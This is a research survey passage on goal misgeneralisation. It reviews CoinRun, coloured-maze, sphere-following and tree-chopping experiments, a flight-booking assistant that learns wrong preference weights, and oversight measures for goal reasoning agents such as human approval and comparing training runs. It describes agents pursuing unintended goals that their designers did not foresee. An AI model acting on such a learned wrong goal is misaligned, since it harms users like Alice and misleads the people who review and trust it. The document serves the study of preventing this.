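It can be hard to tell from an agent's record which goal it is pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5% of the time. Someone who knew only that the trained agent got the coin about 59% of the time might well conclude that the coin was its goal. A plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that the agent was just better at staying alive on its way to the end of the level.

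Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) broadened the definition to cover any learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They also required that the system be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise it fails for lack of skill. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so a system can meet it without representing a goal internally.

Researchers trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and did far worse than if it had moved at random, although its observations included the penalties it was receiving. They also gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer first asks for the values. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it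 asked "What's 6?"

A third experiment had no separate training phase. An agent earned a reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. At first it chopped so poorly that it could earn more only by getting faster. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own progress had made its previous behaviour ineffective. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it never recovered.

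Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples do not show how common it is.

### The same training with a different result

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. These results might suggest that such agents generally go by colour rather than shape.

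Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simpler maze, which let them train over 1,000 agents. They first trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all were as skilful as before.

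Much of the difference came from how computers represent colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green channels of an image. Each agent could learn to find the line through either channel, and the seed determined which. The difference appeared with the green line but not with the red one. Whether agents from different training runs appear to have the same goal therefore depends on which situations people use to compare them.

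The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found some that behaved unlike any of the others. For example, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Varying 2% of the levels helped a lot in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a little variety in training often isn't enough. They trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, for instance by putting the cheese somewhere other than its usual corner. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of the total in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third.

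If the two goals lead to different behavior on 1% of levels, and the wrong goal lowers the score by at most one point on each of those levels, it lowers the average score by at most 0.01 points. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score may therefore never remove the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. An agent that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation.

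In practice, all the regret-based methods worked in the maze with the cheese in the corner when the share of levels was 1%. The best method, which was given the highest possible score for each level, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate that score instead, it did worse than standard training in a maze with keys and chests.

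The method requires a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a reward that is correct in them. A shipowner could simulate storms from every direction, but only if they thought to vary the direction.

These results make the problem easier to prevent in training, but they don't show how often it occurs in agents that people use. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, calls goal misgeneralisation studies the most direct evidence that systems can develop goals spontaneously, and its examples are still the earlier experiments with CoinRun, the maze with cheese, and the keys and chests.

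### What carries over to agents with explicit goals

All these agents chose actions such as moving left or right, so researchers had to infer their goals from their behavior. A GDA agent outputs an explicit goal and passes it to a planner. An example from Shah and colleagues shows how much of the problem remains when the learned knowledge is fully explicit.

An assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, the number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her two past bookings just as well. The last two rows of the table show an invented third booking.

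| Flight | Score with Alice's true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| First booking: cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking: cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| Third booking: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
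| Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. The assistant learned correctly that she avoids stops, but it had no evidence to rule out the wrong weights for cost and night flights. On the third booking, it picks the expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one.

Any agent that learns which goal to adopt can link a goal to the wrong condition. If every storm in its training came from the north, the agent may link sheltering to the north wind, whether it learns with a case base, a table of Q-values or a network. When a storm comes from the south, it may then head for port instead of sheltering.

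However, an agent with a fixed goal list can only misjudge *when* to adopt a goal. Even in the southern storm, ship1 is pursuing a goal that somebody put on its list, unlike the CoinRun agent, which acquired a goal that nobody had thought of.

Agents that select goals by value also avoid a mismatch seen in CoinRun between an agent's value estimates and its actions. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one component that estimated the value of each situation and another that chose actions. The first gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far, so its value estimates would have led to the wrong prediction. Apart from its random choices, LGDA chooses goals directly from its values, so its values and choices can't disagree.

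These advantages depend on a reliable link between a goal and the agent's behaviour. GRL and GDA-C attach each goal to a learned policy. If the coin was always at the right-hand end while such an agent learned to pursue "get the coin", the policy stored under that name might just run to the right, and a reviewer who relied on the name would be falsely confident about what the agent would do.

Some deep learning agents now generate explicit targets and plan towards them, which brings them closer to GDA. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such an agent can reduce goal misgeneralisation with an estimator that rejects bad targets. The paper concentrates on targets that the agent wrongly believes it can reach. Rejecting these would help an agent that keeps aiming for a port that doesn't exist, but it wouldn't help ship1, because the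 port that ship1 heads for in the southern storm is real and reachable.

### Reading the agent's knowledge

The flight example also supports the best argument for agents that learn explicit knowledge, which is that people can inspect and correct what they learn. Anyone who reads the learned weights will notice that the assistant gives extra points for a higher price, and can quickly correct the number. Reviewers can check T-ARTUE's cases in a similar way. If a case for sheltering gives wind direction a weight of 1 and signs of a storm a weight of 0.1, a sailor will notice the error before the agent encounters a storm.

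An agent's goals can also be hard to foresee even when its rules are written by hand, because rules that are sensible separately can interact badly. Suppose ship1 follows one principle of sheltering in the nearest harbour when there are signs of a storm, and another, with a higher importance, of moving away from any hostile vessel within ten miles. A storm approaches while a hostile vessel is three miles off the nearest harbour. The ship heads for the harbour until it is ten miles from the vessel, turns away until it is more than ten miles from it, and then turns back because of the storm. It repeats this and spends the whole storm at sea, which neither rule's author intended.

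An agent with 30 principles has 435 pairs to check, and about a billion combinations that could apply at once. People can list its goals with complete confidence and still fail to predict its behaviour. The main advantage of the rules is that they stay the same. Someone who sees the ship turning back and forth in a simulation can add a rule for that situation and test it without wondering whether the other 30 have changed.

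Inspection works best when there is little to read, such as three weights or a few dozen cases. The reviewer also has to recognise a mistake. A preference for more expensive flights is obviously wrong, but a slightly high weight on the height of the swell could look like good seamanship.

### Making the choice more predictable

One way designers can make an agent's goals easier to foresee is to give it a fixed list of goals. The owner then knows which goals the agent could adopt, but not when it will adopt them, and a goal that is harmless in one situation can be disastrous in another. For example, giving aid is a good goal for a ship, unless that ship is itself sinking. If the agent sometimes chooses goals at random, every goal on the list has to be acceptable in every situation where the agent might choose it.

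Freezing all of the agent's learned knowledge before use keeps its choices the same. The archer example shows that freezing only the goal values isn't enough if the expectations can still change. If the designers also set ε to zero, the agent will respond to the same beliefs in the same way every time, and people can rely on what they saw in simulation.

But freezing an agent's learning also preserves its mistakes. The CoinRun agents had finished training when they ran past the coin, and their behaviour was consistent. A ship that has stopped learning also can't adapt when weed grows on its hull. As a compromise, an owner could let the ship record its experience at sea and learn from it only in port. Before the next voyage, the owner would test the old and new versions in the same few thousand simulated situations, and a person would review each one in which the two versions chose different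 goals.

Expert confirmation makes an agent's choices more predictable in the situations the expert has reviewed. T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically without criticism, which suggests that confirmation guarantees little in other situations if the agent decides what to ask. An owner could instead require approval for every new goal. Nobody would then need to predict the agent's choice, because a person could stop it, but requiring approval is impossible for an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks.

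Shah and colleagues discuss a better way to decide when to ask. The agent keeps several versions of its knowledge that all fit its training, and defers to a person whenever the versions disagree. An assistant that kept both sets of weights would book Alice's first two flights without hesitation and ask about the third. But if the agent needs unanimous agreement, it may ask far too often. It will also fail to ask when all the versions share the same mistake.

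Repeating a training run tests whether the same training would produce the same choices again. If 20 runs choose differently in a storm, their training did not determine the right response to storms, and it would be unwise to trust any of them there. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently learned the wrong goals.

A moderate number of runs is also unlikely to reveal rare outliers. If one run in 512 produces an odd preference, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 1,530 runs. An owner who trains one agent and copies it to every ship avoids differences within the fleet, but if that agent is an outlier, every ship will share its odd preference.

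### Has anyone measured agreement?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how goal preferences vary across training runs, but their agents chose actions directly. We found no comparable measurement for goal reasoning agents in the literature on goal reasoning and trust, though one may exist.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) treats trust in a team of people and autonomous agents as a combination of capability, predictability and integrity. It uses "predictability" to mean knowing what a teammate is doing, which it notes is harder to achieve when agents have different roles or goals. In its simulated mission, the combined measure of trust rises and falls as events unfold. Other work on trust gives operators a display of the agent's current goal and the reasons for it. Both approaches help a person follow an agent that is already at work, but an owner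 deciding whether to deploy it needs to know how it would choose in situations that haven't happened yet.

Agreement would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could train 20 copies of T-ARTUE or LGDA with different seeds, stop the learning, present the same 100 discrepancies to each copy, and count how often two copies choose the same goal. If 14 copies chose to shelter in a particular storm and six chose to continue, 106 of the 190 pairs would agree, or 56%. Copies that chose among five goals at random would agree 20% of the time.

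The T-ARTUE and GDA-C experiments already included repeated training runs, but they compared only the agents' performance, which doesn't show how many trained copies would adopt the same goal. Random GDA was not reliably worse than LGDA, so ten trained copies could have similar scores and still adopt different goals.
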